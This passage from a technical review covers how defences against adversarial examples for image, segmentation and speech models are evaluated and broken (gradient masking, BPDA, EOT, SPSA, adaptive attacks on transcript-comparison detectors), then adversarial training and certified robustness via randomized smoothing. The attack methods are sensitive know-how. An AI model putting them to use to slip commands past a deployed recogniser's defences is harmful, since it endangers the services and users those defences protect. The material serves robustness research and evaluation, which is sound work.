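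Kantchelian and colleagues tested the attack on models that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes. A model with 1,000 trees had a test error of only 0.25%, yet it and a random forest could be fooled by smaller changes than the other five models, under all four measures of distance. For the neural network and one other model, the researchers had to use gradient descent or greedy search, which may have missed smaller changes, so those two models may be less robust than the results suggest.

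They also built a fast greedy attack that changes one pixel at a time, and used it to generate more than 11 million training examples, each with at most 28 altered pixels. Training on these examples lowered the test error to 0.20% and greatly increased the number of pixels an attacker had to change. But the model became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

On this hardened model, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer. Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best solution it found in an hour when it started from the greedy attack's result. This solution is an adversarial example, but because the search was unfinished, the size of its change is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work.

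## Defences that block or distort gradients

A solver can sometimes prove that a decision tree has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. For most other models, developers who claim robustness can only list the attacks that failed. A gradient attack can fail on a vulnerable model because the gradient is useless and the attack can't increase the loss it maximises, or because that loss increases but is a poor proxy for the task loss.

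### Telling a useless gradient from a wrong loss

Rounding a classifier's scores to three decimal places is an example of gradient masking. The predicted class hardly ever changes, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress. In the earlier ten-class example, by contrast, an attacker who maximised cross-entropy reached a loss of 1.61, but the classifier still gave the correct answer.

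| Check | If the gradient is useless | If the loss is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record the loss during the attack | It stays flat or jumps about | It rises, but the output stays correct |
| Maximise the same loss without gradients | The loss gets higher than under PGD | The loss gets no higher |
| Change the loss and keep the optimiser | Usually little change | More damage |
| Raise the budget to its maximum | Some correct outputs may survive | Some correct outputs may survive |

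The second check requires both attacks to use the same loss. This is easy to overlook with structured outputs, because a gradient-free attack can use the word error rate directly. If that attack does more damage than PGD on the CTC loss, the evaluator can't tell whether the optimiser or the loss made the difference. The ranking attacks on Fashion-MNIST had this problem, since the attack on Kendall's tau changed both the optimiser and the loss.

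The click attacks on UGround illustrate the third check. With the same optimiser and budget, replacing the token loss with the soft coordinate raised untargeted success from 27.1% to 72.9%, so the gradients had been usable all along.

However, a new loss can also fix a useless gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marked ballots that are so confident that their probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1. This makes the gradients zero, and a modified loss restores them. An evaluator who gets better results from a new loss should therefore check whether the old loss was rising during the attack.

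The maximum-budget check works because no model can do better than chance when the budget is large enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes then gets at most 10% right. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, became suspicious of a defence whose developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. They traced this result to a numerically unstable series of exponentials and logarithms. After removing it, changing the loss and restarting the attack several times, they reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

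For segmentation, the reliability of this check depends on the performance measure. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set, so a model that labels a grey picture entirely as background has 74% pixel accuracy. Its mIoU is 0.74/21, or 3.5%, because the other 20 classes score zero. A high pixel accuracy at the maximum budget is therefore weak evidence of a faulty attack, while a high mIoU is strong evidence.

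Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list further signs of masking. A single-step gradient attack may succeed more often than one with many steps, an attack without access to the model may succeed more often than one with full access, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend comparing attacks on each input separately, because an average can hide inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also warn that gradient-free attacks do poorly against models with random outputs, so masking is still possible if both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks fail on such a model.

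### The evaluations of 2018

Guo, Rana and colleagues saw a missing gradient as an advantage in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). They altered each picture before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression or by rebuilding it from small patches of other images. They attributed the strength of their best transformations to randomness and to their "non-differentiable nature". Cisse, the lead author of the Houdini paper, was a co-author.

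Athalye and colleagues tested this defence and eight others from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as resistant to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

They found three causes of masking. Some defences include a discrete or numerically unstable step, others make random choices each time they run, and others pass the input through a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The table gives the remaining accuracy of four of the defences.

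| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Original evaluation | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Discrete code for each pixel | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches, and similar methods | Discrete steps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards likelier ones | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

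Their remedy for a discrete step is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its output. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the discrete step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a filter g returns a picture close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

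gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and the true gradient is zero. BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and applies it to the original pixel. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, four steps of 0.01 take it to 0.56, which the defence rounds to 0.6. The attacker's change of 0.04 to the pixel therefore changes the classifier's input by 0.1.

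The replacement applies only to the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes was much less effective and sometimes failed completely. The method for differentiating through a combinatorial solver also keeps the solver's exact answer in the forward pass and substitutes a gradient only in the backward pass.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) requires a smooth function that approximates the discrete step. There is an obvious choice for an image filter but not for a decoder that turns probabilities into a sentence, so attackers of structured models usually replace both the decoder and the task loss with a single surrogate loss.

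BPDA also works on more complex steps, such as thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel with a list of ones and zeros showing which levels its brightness exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise on the backward pass.

The developers had measured 50% accuracy for the version without adversarial training at a budget of 0.031, and the new attack reduced it to zero. The adversarially trained version had also shown a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on another model had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%.

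Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT reduced accuracy to zero on models defended by random resizing and padding, whose developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions with the gradient-free method SPSA. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack finds. Neither obscurity nor the true loss can be computed exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on both.

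SPSA reduced accuracy from 15% to zero for a classifier protected by JPEG compression, and from 75% to 10% for one protected by PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues had used BPDA to reduce accuracy under PixelDefend to 9%. Although the implementations differed, SPSA and BPDA are unrelated search methods, and both found adversarial examples for nearly every image.

A third defence in their study, which cleaned each picture with a neural network, had usable gradients. Its developers had tested it only with perturbations computed against the undefended classifier, and its accuracy in that test was 75%. Accuracy fell to zero when Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together.

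They also applied the test to an adversarially trained classifier, which they did not expect to mask its gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is expected if the gradients are informative, and it makes the large differences on the other defences more convincing as evidence of masking.

The same weakness exists in segmentation. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adapted a gradient attack to random, non-differentiable input transformations. The adapted attack lowered the intersection over union to about that of an undefended model under the ordinary attack.

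### Adapted attacks that used the wrong loss

By 2020, nearly all developers of defences reported testing them with attacks adapted to their own method. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and lowered each one's accuracy or detection rate below what its developers had claimed. The tools for better attacks already existed, but the developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. In several cases, even a perfect optimiser would have failed, because the loss could reach its maximum on an input that was not adversarial.

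One of these defences has a detector for each class. It assigns a picture to the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector gives 5 and the best wrong one gives 3. A perturbation that adds 10 to both raises the attacker's loss from 3 to 13, but the classifier still picks the correct class. Maximising the best wrong score minus the correct score would avoid this problem.

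Another defence fails in both ways. It compares an image's features with one target vector per class and predicts the class whose vector is nearest. Its scores were near 0 for the best class and near −200 for the rest, so their probabilities were around 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which cannot change the predicted class, lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance to each wrong class's target vector lowered it to under 0.5%.

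An attack can succeed even with the wrong loss. EMPIR runs three copies of an image classifier at different numerical precisions and takes a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three copies' predicted probabilities, although fooling two copies would have been enough. They ran PGD for 100 steps and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. EMPIR's developers had run it for 40 steps and reported 13.5% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.1.

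Tests for gradient masking alone would not reveal that an attack uses the wrong loss, which is a greater risk with structured outputs. For example, the segmentation defence DDC-AT had usable gradients, and attacks with suitable losses reduced its mIoU to almost zero.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find defences that had withstood only fixed gradient attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, describes two recent cases. One study attributed inflated results for TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to gradient masking that appears under certain training settings. Another found incorrect gradients in evaluations of defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean inputs. The review concludes that no single procedure detects masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

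*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that the tests can also support a defence. It examines systems that pass pictures through a neural compression model before classifying them. With one compressor, Hyperprior, the system did well against attacks that used the true gradient, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. With another, trained to produce realistic pictures, the true gradient gave the strongest attack or a close second, and the system kept most of its accuracy. Even with this second compressor, BPDA sometimes did more damage than the true gradient at a budget of 16/255, so masking may increase with the budget.

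The evidence is thinner for the object detector in *Fluently Lying* (2026), which uses spiking neurons (artificial neurons that send discrete pulses). White-box attacks affected it strongly, while perturbations from other models had almost no effect. The paper takes this gap as evidence against masking, but perturbations often fail to transfer between very different networks, so the gap would probably appear even if the gradients were partly masked. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

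The same problem affects privacy defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that defence developers had changed the gradients these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more private information. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, and finds that even the surviving methods have serious limits.

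### Detectors that compare transcripts

Some defences for speech recognisers use a discrete measure. Temporal Dependency, a detector from 2019, transcribes a whole recording and then only its first part. It calculates the edit distance between the shorter transcript and the corresponding part of the longer one, and flags the recording if the distance is large. An attacker cannot differentiate the edit distance, but can make it zero by controlling both transcripts so that they match.

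Tramèr and colleagues did this by adding up two differentiable losses, one for the whole recording and one for the first part. If the target is "open the front door" and the first part currently produces eight characters, the target for that part is "open the". They attacked three cut points at once, because the detector could cut the recording at a random point. Every attack produced the target and avoided detection. The median perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

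*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across numerical precisions. The defence runs the same speech recogniser in three number formats: FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which both use 16 bits but allocate them differently. The formats round differently, so an adversarial example made for one may not work in another. Unaltered speech usually gives the same text in all three.

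PVP has two versions. One picks a format at random for each recording and returns that transcript. The other runs all three and computes the average word error rate between pairs of transcripts:

D = (WER₁₂ + WER₁₃ + WER₂₃) / 3

Suppose two formats produce "open the front door" and the third produces "open a front door". The rates are 0, 25% and 25%, so D is 16.7%. The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of unaltered recordings and flags any recording whose score lies too far from it.

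Picking a number format at random weakens targeted attacks but does not prevent them. Against a CTC recogniser trained in FP32, an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack produced the exact target in every FP32 test. With random formats, 38.9% of the outputs differed from the target, but the average word error rate relative to the target was 10.9%, so most of the attacker's words still appeared. Pizarro and colleagues do not report how often the recogniser recovered the correct text, which is the relevant measure for an untargeted attack.

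Changing the number format mostly preserves accuracy on clean inputs. The one clear exception was a sequence-to-sequence speech recogniser trained in FP16, whose word error rate on clean speech rose from 2.9% in FP16 to 5.8% in BF16.

Pizarro and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial recording gets a higher score than a random unaltered one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The table shows results on English recordings against attacks not designed to evade the detector, with ranges over the three training formats. DistriBlock is an earlier detector that uses the recogniser's token probabilities.

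| Recogniser | PVP | Temporal Dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.91–0.98 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

DistriBlock usually outperformed PVP, but PVP needs only the transcripts. It took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for a detector that repeatedly adds random noise.

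### Attacking Precision-Varying Prediction

Pizarro and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They write that an attacker cannot directly optimise the detection score, because the word error rates are computed after decoding. Their attack instead minimises the perturbation size plus the average transcription loss for the target over the three formats. It produced the exact target every time.

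The next table gives results for German recordings and a CTC recogniser trained in FP32. The last column gives the loudness of speech relative to noise, averaged over short segments, so lower values mean louder noise. Both hybrids add DistriBlock's measure of the recogniser's uncertainty about each token. Hybrid A combines it with the PVP score, and Hybrid B computes it separately in each format.

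| Defence | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Speech-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 18.0 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 | 0.69 | 14.5 dB |
| Hybrid A | 0.99 | 0.63 | 8.8 dB |
| Hybrid B | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.5 dB |

PVP alone offered almost no protection. The ordinary attack on the same recogniser had a ratio of 19.0 dB, so avoiding the detector worsened the attacker's ratio by about 1 dB. The other two training formats gave similar results, with AUROC values of 0.47 and 0.48.

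The surrogate works well because it can bring the detection score D to its minimum of zero, which happens when all three formats return the target. An AUROC of 0.48 fits this explanation. If every adversarial recording scores zero and ties count as half, that AUROC implies that about 96% of the unaltered recordings also score zero.

Pizarro and colleagues do not report an attack on the detection score itself. A gradient-free method could attempt one by comparing values of D. It could not lower a score that is already zero, but it might find quieter perturbations, because the surrogate is stricter than the detector. On English speech, unaltered recordings had an average score of 0.17% for the same type of recogniser, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be about 5.4%. If the target has 20 words and one format gets one of them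 wrong, D is 3.3%, so the recording would pass. The attacker could then leave out the noise needed to correct that word.

This matters most for the hybrids. Pizarro and colleagues argue that the hybrids force the attacker to add audible noise, and at −0.5 dB the noise is about as loud as the speech. For recognisers trained in the other two formats, the ratios with Hybrid B were 3.6 and 1.4 dB, so the noise was also loud. But these figures come from one attack run for 1,000 steps, while the ordinary attacks ran for 4,000. They therefore give only an upper limit on the noise an attacker needs, and a better loss or a longer search might reduce that noise.

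The hybrids also detected the adaptive attacks no better than DistriBlock alone. Hybrid A had a lower AUROC, and Hybrid B performed close to chance. Their benefit is that the attack noise is louder, which helps only if a person notices it.

### Does a missing gradient protect a system?

Proponents of non-differentiable defences argue that the strongest known attacks follow gradients, so a system without gradients forces the attacker to use weaker ones. Guo and colleagues made this argument for image filters. Xiao and colleagues later designed a network, k-winners-take-all, to make its gradients useless. Each layer keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the scores jump.

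An input is adversarial because of the output it produces, whether or not the model has a gradient there. Uesato and colleagues point out that returning only the top class instead of probabilities, for instance, makes a model non-differentiable without removing any adversarial examples. The class for each input stays the same, so the same perturbations are harmful. Structured models have discrete decoders even without a defence, and attackers still succeed against them.

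Tramèr and colleagues attacked the k-winners-take-all defence by averaging over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. This reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to zero, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

The second result is worse than adversarial training alone normally achieves. Masking gradients also weakens the attack that generates the training examples, so the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Thermometer encoding had the same problem, leaving 30% accuracy compared with 47% for an adversarially trained model without it. Uesato and colleagues therefore argue that developers should want models that are easy to attack efficiently, because hidden weaknesses are harder to measure and correct.

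A discrete step can still help in ways other than masking gradients. Compression can remove part of a perturbation before it reaches the classifier, and the defence with a realistic compressor in *Keep It Real* kept most of its accuracy even when attackers had useful gradients. An evaluator can separate this benefit from masking by giving the attack a good substitute gradient and measuring how much accuracy remains.

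### When a costlier attack is enough

Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust, even if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. This is right when the claim is about whether adversarial examples exist. But a company that runs a speech service may reasonably ask whether an attacker can find one before the service blocks their account.

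These attacks can require many queries or a lot of computation. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed about two million evaluations per image, which is feasible for a researcher with a copy of the model but not for someone who pays for each query. In the ImageNet attacks described earlier, hiding the probabilities raised the median number of queries by a factor of more than 230. SPSA was computationally intensive against PixelDefend because every query required running the full cleaning procedure.

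Developers can also distort the information that queries return. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes adding a fixed bias to the scores a service returns. An attacker can average away random noise by repeating queries, but not a fixed bias. The defence held up better than two earlier ones against two adaptive attacks, although according to the paper this does not establish why. A label-only attack does not use the scores, so the bias would not affect it if the service still returned the same labels.

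This work falls mainly on attackers who have to query the target. Someone who obtains the model can compute gradients or use BPDA, and someone with a similar model can try transferring perturbations from it. An attacker can also search once for a universal perturbation and reuse it on many inputs.

Noise is a useful barrier only if it changes how the listener responds. A person who hears loud interference on a call may ask the speaker to repeat the sentence, but a voice assistant in an empty room may carry out the command anyway. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that developers specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities before testing. A developer could then claim, for example, that an attacker who sees only transcripts needs more than 100,000 queries to impose a chosen command at a given noise level. Gradient-free attacks can test that claim directly, whereas a failed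 PGD run provides little evidence about it.

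## Training and certifying models against the task loss

A developer can respond to these attacks by changing the model instead of hiding its gradients. Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but the only evidence that it worked is, again, that particular attacks fail. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, including those no attack has found.

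### Training inherits the attacker's loss

Adversarial training alternates between attacking each training example and updating the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. The attack usually consists of a few PGD steps on the training loss, so the model becomes robust to perturbations that increase this loss.

In the earlier ten-class example, an inner attack that maximises cross-entropy would select perturbation A for training, which is harmless, instead of B, which makes the output wrong. The update may also correct B, but this is certain only once the highest cross-entropy within the budget is below 0.69.

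The surrogate still gives an upper bound on the error if the inner attack finds the exact maximum, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it removes all guarantees of robustness. But PGD may miss the maximum, and on many images the maximum is too high to rule out an error. Even the most robust of the nine leading CIFAR-10 models that Robey and colleagues tested misclassified about 29% of the test images under AutoAttack.

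### Attack losses as training losses

Croce and colleagues found that adversarially training segmentation models with the losses from their SEA attack gave no improvement over cross-entropy. A better attack loss might produce a more robust model if a weak inner attack limits what the model learns, but they had expected no improvement because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon loss good for attacks make it bad for training.

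The confidently misclassified pixel from the segmentation section illustrates the conflict. Cross-entropy gives it a large gradient, the Jensen-Shannon loss a small one and the masked loss none. An attacker wants to ignore this pixel because it is already wrong, but a developer wants to correct it, and the model would learn nothing from it with the masked loss.

This explanation applies to the parameter update, the second step of training. A developer could still use an attack loss to find the perturbation and cross-entropy to update the model. The earlier Cityscapes results of Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the choice of inner attack can matter, since the model trained on SegPGD examples withstood their ten attacks better than the one trained on PGD examples. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to generalise from the negative result.

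### Starting from a robust classifier

Croce and colleagues improved training by initialising the backbone of the segmentation model with the parameters of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, instead of the standard ImageNet classifier that developers normally use. They initialised the rest of the network at random, as usual, and then trained the whole model with PGD on cross-entropy at a budget of 4/255.

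The table gives the mIoU of a UPerNet model on Pascal VOC, in percent. The figures under attack are for SEA.

| Starting classifier | PGD steps | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
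| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

With five PGD steps and 50 epochs, the robust start raised the mIoU at 8/255 from 28.2% to 34.6%. The ordinary start reached 35.1% after 300 epochs, so on this dataset the main benefit is speed. An epoch with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary epoch, so saving 250 epochs of five-step training is equivalent to saving about 1,500 ordinary epochs. This excludes the computation needed to make the classifier robust, but developers can download robust classifiers.

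The first row shows that a training recipe from classification can fail for segmentation. Croce and colleagues note that two steps and 50 epochs are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust, but the same schedule left the segmentation model with an mIoU of 0.1%. They think adversarial training is harder for segmentation because the attack problem is harder.

On ADE20K, the robust start gave an mIoU of 17.2% at 4/255 after 128 epochs, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary start. Even 32 epochs from the robust start gave 13.7%. The paper does not report a longer run from the ordinary start on this dataset, so it is unclear whether that model would have caught up.

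More robust models can also be less accurate on clean images. On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained from a robust classifier scored 47.7% under attack at 4/255, while one trained with DDC-AT scored 0%. However, the first model's clean mIoU was 68.9%, seven points lower than the DDC-AT model's.

### Training with one margin problem per class

Robey and colleagues also used their BETA attack, which solves one margin problem per wrong class, as the inner attack in training. The parameter update then lowers the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA finds, so the attacker and the developer optimise different functions.

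The main change was in robust overfitting, where accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then falls. For each CIFAR-10 model, the table compares the best version saved during training with the final one, at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any attack in the study, because an attack that misses adversarial examples can only make a model look more accurate than it is.

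| Training method | 10-step PGD, best version | 10-step PGD, final version | Lowest, best version | Lowest, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% | 39.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 49.1% | 41.1% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

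Training with ten-step BETA almost eliminated the drop. But a developer who saves the best version of a PGD-trained model gives up only 0.7 points compared with the best BETA-trained version. How much overfitting appears also depends on the attack used to test the model. APGD, normally stronger than PGD, left the final PGD-trained model with 42.6% accuracy, which would suggest a drop of less than two points. PGD reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.5%, so APGD must have missed some adversarial examples.

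Robey and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correct attack objective, but the extra computation could also have caused it. With nine wrong classes, ten steps of BETA require 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. Their comparison doesn't include PGD training with 90 steps or nine restarts, which would help separate the two explanations.

Structured outputs have too many margin problems for this kind of training, as they did for attacks. A segmentation map with 100,000 pixels and 21 classes has 2 million pairs of a pixel and a wrong label. Solving a margin problem for each pair, with ten steps per problem, would take 20 million gradient computations per image per epoch.

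The perturbation with the smallest margin might also flip only one pixel, whereas the developer wants the model to resist perturbations that ruin the whole map. The developer could instead train against a few harmful competitors, such as those from loss-augmented decoding, but a positive margin against those few would not rule out other errors.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates without running an attack or computing a gradient. It turns an existing classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the method works for large image classifiers.

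Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent class has a probability p above 1/2. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can then change the smoothed output, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, so R is 0.17 when σ = 0.25. With the same σ and p = 0.95, R is 0.41.

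The formula works because a perturbation only shifts the distribution of noisy inputs, and most of the shifted distribution overlaps the original. A shift of length r can lower the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This bound equals 1/2 at r = R, so the top class keeps its majority for any shift shorter than R.

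The model can contain any decoder or discrete step, since the developer only has to run it on noisy copies of the input and count the outputs. The certificate applies to the smoothed model and, because it relies on sampling, holds with a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.

### Voting on each pixel

A whole segmentation map is hard to certify as a single class because two noisy copies of an image rarely give exactly the same map. If each of 100 pixels independently keeps its label in 99% of the copies, the most common map appears in only 37% of them, which is too few for a certificate. Certifying each pixel and taking the smallest radius also fails, because a single unstable pixel brings the radius to zero.

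Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by letting the model abstain. Their method, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a few noisy copies, and note the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. Run it on a fresh set of noisy copies, and count how often each pixel gets that label.
3. Return the label if the counts show that its probability is above a threshold τ. Otherwise, abstain on that pixel.

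Every pixel with a label then keeps it under any perturbation of length up to σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

The third step needs a strict statistical test because a Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a 0.1% chance of error at each one could produce some 2,100 false certificates. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.75, a pixel then needs the same label in at least 98 of 100 copies. Fischer and colleagues mainly use the Holm correction, which starts with the clearest cases and relaxes the test as it certifies more pixels. Once it has certified 90% of the pixels, 97 copies are enough.

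The next table gives their results on 100 images per dataset, with σ = 0.25 and a certified radius of 0.17. Pascal Context is a collection of photographs labelled with 59 object and background classes.

| Model | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU | Pascal Context accuracy | Pascal Context mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 81% | 77% | 42% |
| Trained on noisy images | 91% | 57% | 53% | 18% |
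| SegCertify | 88% | 59% | 55% | 22% |

SegCertify abstained on 11% of the pixels in Cityscapes and 22% in Pascal Context. Most of the drop in mIoU comes from training the model to tolerate noise, and certification itself reduces accuracy only slightly. Certification takes about 93 seconds per Cityscapes image, compared with half a second for the ordinary model.

The certificate guarantees the labels of individual pixels, so it does not directly bound mIoU under attack. Suppose a class has 90 pixels, and the model certifies the correct label for 80 of them and never certifies this label elsewhere. If the model abstains on 30 pixels of other classes, an attacker might make it assign all 30 to this class, so the guaranteed IoU is only 80/(90 + 30) = 0.67. Counting only the certified pixels would give 80/90 = 0.89, which overstates the guarantee. The class-balanced accuracy used in attacks on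 mIoU does not solve this problem, because it is an upper bound on mIoU and a certificate needs a lower bound.

A radius of 0.17 is also tiny compared with the budgets in the attack experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value in a Cityscapes image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 79. A perturbation of length 0.17, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a fiftieth of one brightness level. The certificate therefore provides little assurance against attacks like SEA, though it covers larger changes to a few pixels.

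Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) aims to reduce abstentions by certifying an unstable pixel for a broader class. For instance, if a pixel's label alternates between "car" and "bus", the model might still certify it as "vehicle". *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the theorem of Fischer and colleagues to maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

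### Bounding the change in the whole output

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) covers outputs such as sentences and bounding boxes, which have no fixed set of pixels to vote on. It bounds how far the whole output can move under a distance that the developer chooses. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy inputs, where a ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre.

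Let z be the smoothed output for the original input. Suppose a ball of radius R around z contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every input within the budget. For an attacked input, the smallest ball that contains at least half has some centre z′ and a radius of at most R. The two balls together hold more than 100% of the noisy outputs, so they must share at least one output y. The triangle inequality then gives

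distance(z, z′) ≤ distance(z, y) + distance(y, z′) ≤ R + R = 2R

Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too long, so the method picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball centered on that output has at most twice the smallest possible radius, which weakens the guarantee to 3R.

To find R, the developer samples outputs for the original input and measures their distances from z. With the settings in the face-detection experiment below, R is the distance that covers about 89% of the samples if the perturbation can be up to σ long, and 99.95% if it can be up to 2σ long. For much longer perturbations, the required share exceeds 100% and the method fails.

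Word edit distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so this approach could also certify a speech recogniser. Suppose a recording has 20 words, the smoothed transcript contains one error, and R is two edits. An attack can then change the smoothed transcript by at most six edits. The attacked transcript therefore has at most seven errors, so its word error rate is at most 35%.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a face detector, using one minus the intersection over union as the distance. For perturbations of length up to 0.5 and half as much noise, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2, so for at least half the images, the box under attack was guaranteed to overlap the original one by at least 80%. The guarantee is relative to the model's own output, which may already be wrong. If the original box is 0.1 from the true one, the attacked box could be 0.3 from it, an overlap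 of 70%. Each certificate took one to three minutes to compute.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the distance used. The bound grows from 3R to 10R for a perceptual image distance that satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality.

### One perturbation for all outputs

Certifying pixels separately overestimates the total damage because it allows the attacker a different perturbation for each pixel. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) calculate how many outputs can change under a single perturbation. Their method uses the fact that in some models each output depends on only part of the input.

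Suppose a small image has three separate regions, and the model labels two output pixels from each. Each output pixel has a certificate that its label stays the same if at most one input value in its region changes. The attacker may change three input values in total.

Considered separately, none of the six outputs is safe, because the attacker could use all three changes in that output's region, so the bound is six wrong labels. But breaking both outputs in one region takes two changes, which leaves only one for the other two regions. At most two labels can therefore change, and the joint certificate guarantees that at least four stay the same.

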